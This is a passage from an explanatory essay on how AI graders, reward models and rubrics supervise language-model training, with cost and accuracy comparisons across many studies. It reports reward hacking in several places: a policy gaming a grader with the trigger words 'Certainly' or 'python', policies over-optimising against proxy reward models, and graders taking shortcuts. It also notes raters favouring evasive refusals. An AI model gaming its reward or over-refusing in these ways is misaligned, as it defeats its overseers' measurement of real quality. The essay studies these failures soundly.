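The figure of 360,000 assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that it consistently overrates answers with jargon by an amount $b$. The average of $n$ labels then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the random variation of a single label. More labels reduce only the second term. After a million of them, the policy has learned the grader's taste for jargon very precisely.

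Training can also make such mistakes more common. A grader might judge everything correctly except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase. If 10% of the policy's answers are wrong and contain the phrase, the grader starts with 90% accuracy, and each of its labels is worth 0.64 by the formula. But training rewards the phrase, and once half of the answers are wrong and contain it, the grader's accuracy has fallen to 50%.

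Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built graders like this for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. With a correct grader, the model reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the grader also passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model began its answers with the word and still got most of the sums right, but it earned full reward whether or not they were right, so training stopped improving its arithmetic. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number.

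Consistent false negatives did less damage. When the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and then caught up. Egashira and colleagues also found that the grader's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, and that training could collapse even when false positives were very rare at first, so a developer can't establish premise 5 by measuring a grader's accuracy once before training.

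Real graders make this kind of mistake too. In one study cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Random mistakes at 81% accuracy should only have slowed the improvement. Adding more judges may not help much, since another study in the survey estimated that nine leading models together provide only about two independent votes.

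Human labels can also have shared faults. One of the datasets Banerjee and colleagues tested infers people's preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. All three models they trained on it performed worse than before that training. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not bring the results up to those from better human data.

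Human effort can, however, have the most effect when a grader's mistakes are consistent. A person who discovers that a grader passes every answer containing "python" can fix all of its later labels at once, while an hour of direct labelling yields 25 labels. People can also use a small sample of their own verdicts to correct a grader's average verdict. The fifth premise is plausible where people can spot the pattern in the mistakes, and much weaker where they would make the same mistakes themselves.

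### Experiments with a fixed budget

Shlegeris's post asked for research on the trade-off between the quality and quantity of labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off a few months later in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced a correct label at one dollar, a made-up unit for whatever a good label costs, and a poor one at ten cents. The poor labels came from a language model with half a billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, learned yes-or-no classification tasks first from the poor labels and then from correct ones.

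The best way to spend the money changed with the budget. Up to $64, it was best to buy only poor labels. Between $256 and $1,024, a mixture did better than either kind alone, and above that it was best to buy only correct labels. The change was gradual, and on the three tasks that Mallen and Belrose used to compare training methods, the best result at $1,025 still came from a mixture with 30% poor labels. Accuracy with the best mixture was 70% for $65, 77% for $257 and 87% for $4,097.

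The formula $n(2p-1)^2$ doesn't predict this switch. When ten poor labels cost as much as one correct label, it favours the poor ones at every budget, provided they are at least 66% accurate. Mallen and Belrose explain the switch by diminishing returns, since buying more poor labels helps little once the larger model has learned nearly everything it can from them. We would expect this if the small model made consistent mistakes, because random ones would keep averaging out.

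The study's budgets also leave out the 8,000 correct labels that the small model learned each task from. At the study's prices, those labels would have cost $8,000, almost twice the largest budget. The omission doesn't matter if the poor labels stand for the work of hurried human raters. But if they stand for the work of a model grader, the 8,000 labels count towards the human hours in the cost model, and none of the budgets could have paid for them.

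Banerjee and colleagues compared human and model-made data at realistic prices. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one or the other, and measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. On general helpfulness, a few hundred dollars' worth of model-made comparisons produced most of the possible improvement. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human comparisons, which made little difference. At $13,000, the best human dataset outperformed the model-made data for two of the three models. On summarising, human data never matched model-made data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with model-made data and 59% with human data.

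Spending more on the cheap data also soon stopped helping. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when its budget for model-made data rose to $1,000. Mixing the two kinds of data didn't help either. At $13,000, every mixture tried for Llama on summarising did worse than either kind alone. Mallen and Belrose did find useful mixtures, but they trained on the poor labels first and the correct ones last, while Banerjee and colleagues combined both sources in one run.

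The results favour cheap labels at small budgets, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels themselves. The human and model-made datasets contained different questions and answers, so some of the difference in results may come from better-written answers. The judge model that measured the win rates agreed with two of the researchers on only 66% to 78% of comparisons, although the two researchers agreed with each other no more often on average. The one-cent price also excludes the human work that had already gone into the off-the-shelf judge.

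### Could a few expensive labels do better?

Shlegeris himself raised the most serious objection to relying on quick labels. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers may do best to collect far fewer labels and spend far more time on each. If a run needed only 10,000 labels, the fifty raters could spend ten of their 100,000 hours on each one, and premise 2 would be false.

Some evidence suggests that larger models need fewer labels. When Mallen and Belrose repeated their experiment on exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels. They call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's training service may have had other advantages. The tasks also mostly required reporting existing knowledge,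 which should take fewer labels than learning a new skill.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning on mathematics with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the share of problems a model gets wrong, $L$, falls with the amount of training data $D$ roughly as

$$L\propto D^{-k},\qquad k=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+s_0/s},$$

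where $s$ is the model's size and $K_{\max}$ and $s_0$ are constants. A larger model has a higher $k$ and gets more from the same data, but $k$ can never exceed $K_{\max}$, and the gains were already shrinking beyond 32 billion parameters. If this pattern continues, size alone won't reduce the need for labels indefinitely. Tan and colleagues could also reuse each problem up to 25 times with no significant loss, but this saves only problems and answer keys, not verdicts.

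Even if direct labelling came to need far fewer labels, it wouldn't automatically be the better use of human effort, because the grader is a model too. If the grader also learns from fewer examples as it gets larger, it needs less human work too. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched the result of 200,000 comparisons in ordinary RLHF with fewer than 20,000, although a large reward model simulated the human choices. The method relied on a second reward model, which was updated after every batch and scored sixteen answers to each question. Versions without this second model were not competitive. So fewer human labels were needed, but a model still supplied most of the training signal.

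A label that takes ten hours has to do more than reduce random mistakes. By the formula, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% makes a label only 1.5 times as valuable, but ten hours is 250 times as long as a quick judgement. The extra time is worthwhile if careful work removes a mistake that all the quick labels share, or if the policy has already learned what it can from quick labels. Both seem more likely on difficult work, such as looking for a hidden flaw in a large program, than on the Moon question.

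An experiment could settle which use of human time works best for a particular kind of task, provided experts can judge that task reliably, even if slowly. Researchers would fix the total number of human hours and train three copies of the same policy. One copy would learn from thousands of quick human labels, another from a few hundred slow ones, and the third from an AI grader, with the hours spent building and checking the grader included in the total. Experts who took no part in the training would then assess the finished policies.

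Repeating this with policies of several sizes would show how many human hours each approach needs to reach the same quality. If the hours for slow, direct labels fall faster with size than the hours for the grader, direct labelling will eventually need fewer hours. Mallen and Belrose came closest, but they studied classification and had a model produce the poor labels. Banerjee and colleagues counted realistic costs but used only one model size and trained on fixed datasets.

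Experiments on small models might be enough to decide part of how to spend an annotation budget. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that splits between demonstrations and feedback that were good for small models usually remained good for larger ones. The best balance between cheap and expensive labels may not carry over so well, since in Mallen and Belrose's experiment it moved towards fewer, better labels as the models grew.

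## Reward models that learn from a small set of human judgements

The efficiency argument depends on a model that can learn to judge outputs after seeing far fewer human judgements than the number of judgements a training run uses. The reward model in RLHF is the standard attempt to build one.

### From comparisons to scores

People are more consistent when they pick the better of two outputs than when they give each one a mark, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every rollout. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. It gives every output $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

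$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Suppose the clear answer to the Moon question has a score of 2, the answer with unexplained jargon has 1, and the wrong answer has −1. By the formula, raters prefer the clear answer to the one with jargon 73% of the time, the one with jargon to the wrong one 88% of the time, and the clear answer to the wrong one 95% of the time. Adding 10 to every score would not change these percentages. Chess ratings work in much the same way, and they also predict the result of a game between two players who have never met.

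A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$-\log P(\text{the rater's choice}).$$

If a rater picks the clear answer over the jargon, as the scores predict, this loss is 0.31 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks the jargon, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores closer together, 2.7 times as strongly. Over many comparisons, the scores come to depend on features of the text, such as whether the astronomy is right, so the model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

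Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used this method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 human comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy on its scores. Raters preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so even a very good reward model couldn't have predicted every choice.

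The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. Its reward was

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The second term lowers the reward for outputs that have become much more probable than they were at the start. Stiennon and colleagues added it partly to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model had learned from.

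### A backflip from an hour of feedback

The approach came from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that are hard to write down as a reward function. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch, so contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and usually chose within five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's scores.

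People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the abstract of the conference version gives a figure of about 0.1%. For the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of a run's 50 million steps, or about half a percent.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched the results of training on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. But in the racing game Enduro, it outperformed an agent trained by the same algorithm on the real score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

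Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In these experiments the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos, so they had no score to compare with direct labelling.

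Five hours of feedback for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. That was reasonable for two-second clips, but a rater who has to read a long answer or check a research plan needs far more than five seconds per judgement.

### When the score rises and quality falls

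A reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and a policy trained on its scores for long enough will exploit the difference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the outputs raters compared, the reward model may learn that longer is better in general. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. This is called over-optimisation: the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

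Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose "gold" scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and used its square root, $d$. One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed

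$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty above) describes how strongly the proxy's mistakes lower it. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=2.5$ with a gold score of 1.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The gold score falls back to zero at $d=5$, but that would take about 200 billion answers per question, so best-of-$n$ is unlikely to get that far. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point.

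Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so training could continue for longer before quality fell. Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. In their experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would, but didn't raise the best score the policy could reach at a given distance.

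More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it. A developer therefore needs a minimum number of judgements before a reward model is useful, which favours direct labelling for very small runs.

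Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

The developer should therefore let the policy move further only as $\log M$ grows. A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

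They tested the effect of $M$ using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. According to the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so.

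These rapidly diminishing returns support the case for a small set of judgements, though the exact numbers may not hold for human judgements. The gold model supplied all the labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool without training a policy. Each question contributed 300 comparisons, so 10,000 comparisons came from about 34 questions, many fewer than human datasets usually cover.

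### Why the labels have to keep coming

As the policy changes, it begins to produce outputs unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Comparisons from later in training would have included these volleys, so a rater could have marked them down.

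Labels used directly on a policy go out of date, but a reward model can keep learning from old comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, again with a model in place of the raters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, fitted a reward model and trained a policy. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest. After the first round, a policy that moved too far from its starting point got a negative gold score, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at large distances.

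Most of the benefit came in the early rounds, and gains were shrinking after three. Gao and colleagues had expected a similar pattern. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds with fresh labels raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$, so going from four rounds to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to four.

Timing also matters, because Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimised policies were hard to repair, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable approach, although it discarded earlier progress.

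A developer can also get more out of the labels already collected. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) refitted the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons that resembled the policy's current outputs. This beat standard RLHF on summaries and chatbot answers without any new labels. The method probably works best when the policy has changed only moderately, since reweighting can't show how raters would judge a trick they never saw.

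### Written feedback from a scarce expert

A comparison records only which output the rater preferred. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, asked whether a scarce expert could achieve more by explaining each judgement in writing. They start from the shortage of time that Shlegeris described. Their training loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy on the scores of a proxy, which is a language model that grades its outputs.
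2. Stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. Collect written feedback from the expert on new outputs.
4. Use the feedback to update the proxy, then continue training.

Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, detailed enough for somebody to carry out in about a week. In both cases the proxy was the same model as the policy. The experts were models too, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan, then scored the story or plan from 0 to 100.

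To estimate the ceiling, Ye and Benton trained the policies directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judged outputs. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They stopped these runs by hand when the outputs became too repetitive, so the exact ceiling depends partly on their judgement of when to stop.

The simplest alternative was to give the proxy the expert's grading instructions without feedback and stop training once the expert's scores fell. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans, so the baseline was much harder to beat for plans. Ye and Benton also tried using feedback to improve the policy's instructions, without changing its parameters. That recovered nothing for stories and 25% of the gap for plans.

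| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on expert scores | 100% | Baseline | 100% | Baseline |
| Proxy with the expert's instructions | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Proxy prompted with feedback | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
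| Fine-tuned proxy, less data | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, more data | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | A smaller saving |

#### Putting the feedback in the prompt

In the main prompting method, the expert model read ten outputs with its own grading and the proxy's, then wrote a rubric to bring the proxy's judgements closer to its own. Ye and Benton generated ten or twenty versions of the rubric, depending on the task, and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. The story task used about 3,000 expert samples in total. Writing a rubric needed only ten of them, but comparing the versions needed 800, and each check for over-optimisation needed another 100.

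Nearly all the improvement came from the first rubric. Later ones could not correct the proxy enough once the policy had trained against it. For research plans, the feedback added nothing, since the 35% was no better than the 39% from the expert's instructions alone. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance.

They also looked for a way to predict whether a proxy would be useful before training on it. To a first approximation, one update changes the expert's average score by

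$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's score minus its average for that prompt. If the proxy and the expert tend to favour the same outputs for a given prompt, this is positive and training should help. Between similar proxies, the one that agreed more with the expert was usually the better choice. But the formula often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling, and the agreement declined during training, so a developer still needs to check the policy's actual outputs.

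#### Fine-tuning the proxy on the feedback

Fine-tuning worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's entire response, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score. They repeated this every few hundred steps on new outputs. In the smallest version for stories, the proxy began with 3,000 expert samples and received 1,500 more at each update, while in the largest it began with 20,000 and received 10,000 more. Fine-tuning on too few samples at first made the proxy agree less with the expert, so the initial batch had to be large.

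They also tested whether the later feedback had been necessary by training new policies from scratch with proxies saved at different stages. The proxies that had learned from the second or third batch of feedback recovered the whole gap, but the first proxy, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not.

The table measures savings in samples, but a critique takes longer to write than a score. The multiples imply about 150,000 samples for direct training on stories and 50,000 for the largest fine-tuning run. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read and score a story, or thirty minutes in total if they also write a critique. Both approaches then take 25,000 hours, so the threefold saving in samples saves no time. The twentyfold saving, which achieves 80% of the gain, still reduces the hours almost sevenfold. Under the same assumption, a tenfold saving in samples for research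 plans would reduce the hours a little over threefold.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works with a human expert. Opus was a stronger model than either policy, never got tired, and wrote long critiques in a consistent format, although its scores for the same story varied by four or five points. Opus also graded the final results, so a policy that learned to get higher scores from Opus without writing better stories would have counted as a success. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice because training was expensive.

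### Why explanations worked better than bare scores

To test whether the written feedback mattered, Ye and Benton trained another proxy for stories on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run used. This proxy agreed well with the expert after every update, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. They also trained a proxy on the critiques without the scores, and it did as well as one trained on the full responses with the same amount of data. A human expert might therefore be able to write comments and skip the scores.

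A score of 62 could reflect a weak ending, a cliché or a muddled plot. A proxy given only scores may learn to reward any feature that correlates with high ones, such as length, which the policy can then exploit. A critique that identifies the muddled plot gives the proxy a criterion it can apply to stories quite different from its examples.

This explanation is plausible, but the score-only proxy also output a number directly, while the other proxies wrote out their reasoning first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which also deals with creative writing, suggests that the reasoning itself may matter. It tests a small grader that reasons before choosing between two stories. The small grader agreed with a stronger grader 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. A fairer test of the written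 feedback would give a reasoning proxy only the expert's scores.

On fixed test sets, the graders in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which learned from people's written comments, did better than reasoning graders built from the same base models and trained only on whether their verdicts were right. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, however, reward models that output only a number were still more accurate than the reasoning graders. Yet the score-only Qwen3-8B proxy, which is about that size, failed quickly when a policy trained against it. Accuracy on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor guide to how long a reward model will remain useful in training.

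### Choosing which outputs the expert sees

Active selection means spending scarce expert time on the outputs likely to teach the proxy most. Ye and Benton tried two versions with the prompted proxies, and neither brought the proxy closer to the expert than choosing outputs at random did. One version chose the outputs whose grades varied most when the proxy graded them ten times. The other chose those where the proxy and the expert disagreed most, which couldn't have saved any labelling because it required expert feedback on every candidate.

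The small size of each prompt probably explains much of this, since each rubric was written from only ten graded outputs. Two rubrics written from the same ten outputs differed in quality by more than the average difference between selection methods. Ye and Benton did not test selection for fine-tuning, where thousands of samples might average out that variation.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also found almost no benefit from active selection in a larger study that trained policies directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Active selection made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long, and the policies won no more comparisons than with random selection. They suggest that a policy's own new answers are varied enough for random selection to work well. Active selection did help the weakest model, Gemma-2B. With one judge, its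 average score on general tests fell by 9.6 points under random selection but did not fall under active selection. The study tested only one active selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to what is worth labelling. A reward model may be unsure about two answers because they are equally good, and then a rater's choice gives it very little information. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that several established methods did worse than random selection because they chose pairs of high-quality answers that were too close in quality. Two methods that looked for a clear difference in quality did better than random selection. Christiano and colleagues had chosen clips on which several reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this made the results worse.

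Active selection has worked in other cases. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model that grades each step of a solution learned more from 256,000 selected examples than from the same number chosen at random from a pool of more than a million.

Asghari and colleagues also achieved their tenfold reduction in comparisons partly by selecting which answers to compare. From sixteen answers to each question, they chose the pair for which 100 small reward predictors gave the most varied predictions. If the question is about a comment's sentiment, for example, the rater might compare "positive" with "neutral", because comparing "positive" with "positive sentiment" would reveal almost nothing. Some of the reduction came from updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, which outperformed ordinary RLHF even with randomly chosen pairs.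 They also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but that extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 they tested.

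## Model graders that follow written principles and rubrics

Reward models use judgements of particular outputs to learn what people want. A capable language model can also follow written instructions, so people can describe a good output once and have the model apply the description to every rollout. They then spend their time writing and correcting the instructions.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic was the first developer to document this approach at scale. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles for each of two training stages. One principle, for example, is to prefer the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

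The first stage starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The model receives a randomly chosen principle and criticises its own answer. In the example, it writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism, and now advises against the idea.
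4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

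In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the label. Labels that kept these probabilities, such as 80% for A, worked much better than labels choosing A outright. The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons. A reward model learned from these and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

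People therefore still labelled helpfulness, and they also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. But labelling harmlessness by hand would have taken about 7,300 hours at 25 comparisons an hour. Crowdworkers judged the model trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels.

Written principles are also easier to change than a set of labels. In Anthropic's earlier data, workers often favoured evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", because they had to choose the more harmless answer. Correcting this would mean collecting new human labels. When the model trained on principles began to react too harshly, or to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles and generated new labels. This seemed to help, although they judged this only by reading the outputs.

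### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A general principle leaves the grader to work out what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A rubric lists it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, had a model check each criterion separately and combined the results:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weight is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. A "pitfall" criterion describes a common mistake and has a weight of 0.9. An answer meets it by avoiding the mistake.

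Take the prompt "Explain in two sentences why the Moon changes shape over a month" and two invented answers:

- Answer 1: "As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see more or less of its sunlit half. The illuminated fraction depends on its elongation."
- Answer 2: "The Earth casts its shadow on the Moon. As the Moon moves, the shadow covers more or less of it."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
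|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that we see a changing share of the sunlit half | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not blame the Earth's shadow | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Has exactly two sentences | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses no unexplained technical terms | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34 |

Answer 2 earns a third of the marks for being short and plain, even though its explanation is wrong. This does no harm while the policy also produces correct answers, which score higher. But if every attempt were wrong, training would favour the best-presented one. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, prevents this by cancelling the credit for all other criteria when an answer meets a pitfall criterion. Under that rule, Answer 2 would score 0.

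A program could count the sentences more reliably than a model could. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore uses a program to check such criteria and a model only for those that require understanding language. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but a single mark makes it harder to see why an answer received the mark it did.

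### Who writes the rubrics

A grader can use a rubric, like an answer key, to score any number of attempts at the same question. Gunjal and colleagues' policy answered each question 16 times per update. Judging 16 answers by hand takes 38 minutes at 25 an hour, so a rubric that takes 20 minutes to write saves time from the first update. But they had about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science, and writing a rubric for each at that rate would have taken about 13,000 hours. They had models write the rubrics instead, with 7 to 20 criteria each, based on a reference answer.

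They compared several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of 10 without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
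| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

These results suggest that an expert may only need to write or approve a good answer, which a model can then turn into criteria. However, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both gave the training rewards and graded the tests, so the trained models may partly have learned what this grader accepts.

For medical questions, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than a separate rubric for each question. Ye and Benton found the reverse for short stories, where one shared rubric helped but separate rubrics for each topic made almost no difference. A rubric for a medical question can list the particular facts that the answer depends on, but a story topic of a few words doesn't supply such facts. Each topic rubric was also based on only two to six stories graded by the expert model.

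People can also supervise the model that writes the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people choose the better of two research reports, and the model earns a reward if its rubric gives the one they chose the higher score.

### Training a grader to reason before it scores

The feedback model in Constitutional AI could give its verdict without explaining it, whereas a *generative reward model* writes an assessment before giving a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 27 billion parameters, trained at DeepSeek. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes the principles that matter for that question, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10.

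They first tested whether such principles help. On difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. A grader therefore has to learn which principles are useful, and the training has two stages:

1. The model assesses answers whose correct ranking the researchers already know. They discard the assessments that get the ranking wrong, drop the questions that the model always gets right, and train the model on the remaining assessments.
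2. The model then learns by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

The second stage trains the grader by reinforcement learning, with a reward that can be verified against existing human preference data. The grader can therefore learn from one human comparison many times. The reward depends only on the scores, so a grader can earn it even when its reasons are bad. When Liu and colleagues told the model the right answer in advance to help with hard examples, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) also checks the reasons, by splitting a grader's critique into single claims and comparing them with human critiques.

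A generative grader can also assess the same answer several times. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers before each assessment and added up the scores. They found that this could improve a grader more than making it larger. They also used another model to filter out poor assessments.

Averaging repeated assessments doesn't help every grader. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used an off-the-shelf version of Google's PaLM 2 to compare summaries. A single assessment generated without randomness agreed with people 78.0% of the time, but the average of 16 randomly varied assessments agreed 73% to 76% of the time. The randomness may have worsened the reasoning of a model that had no special training as a grader.

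### What a label costs

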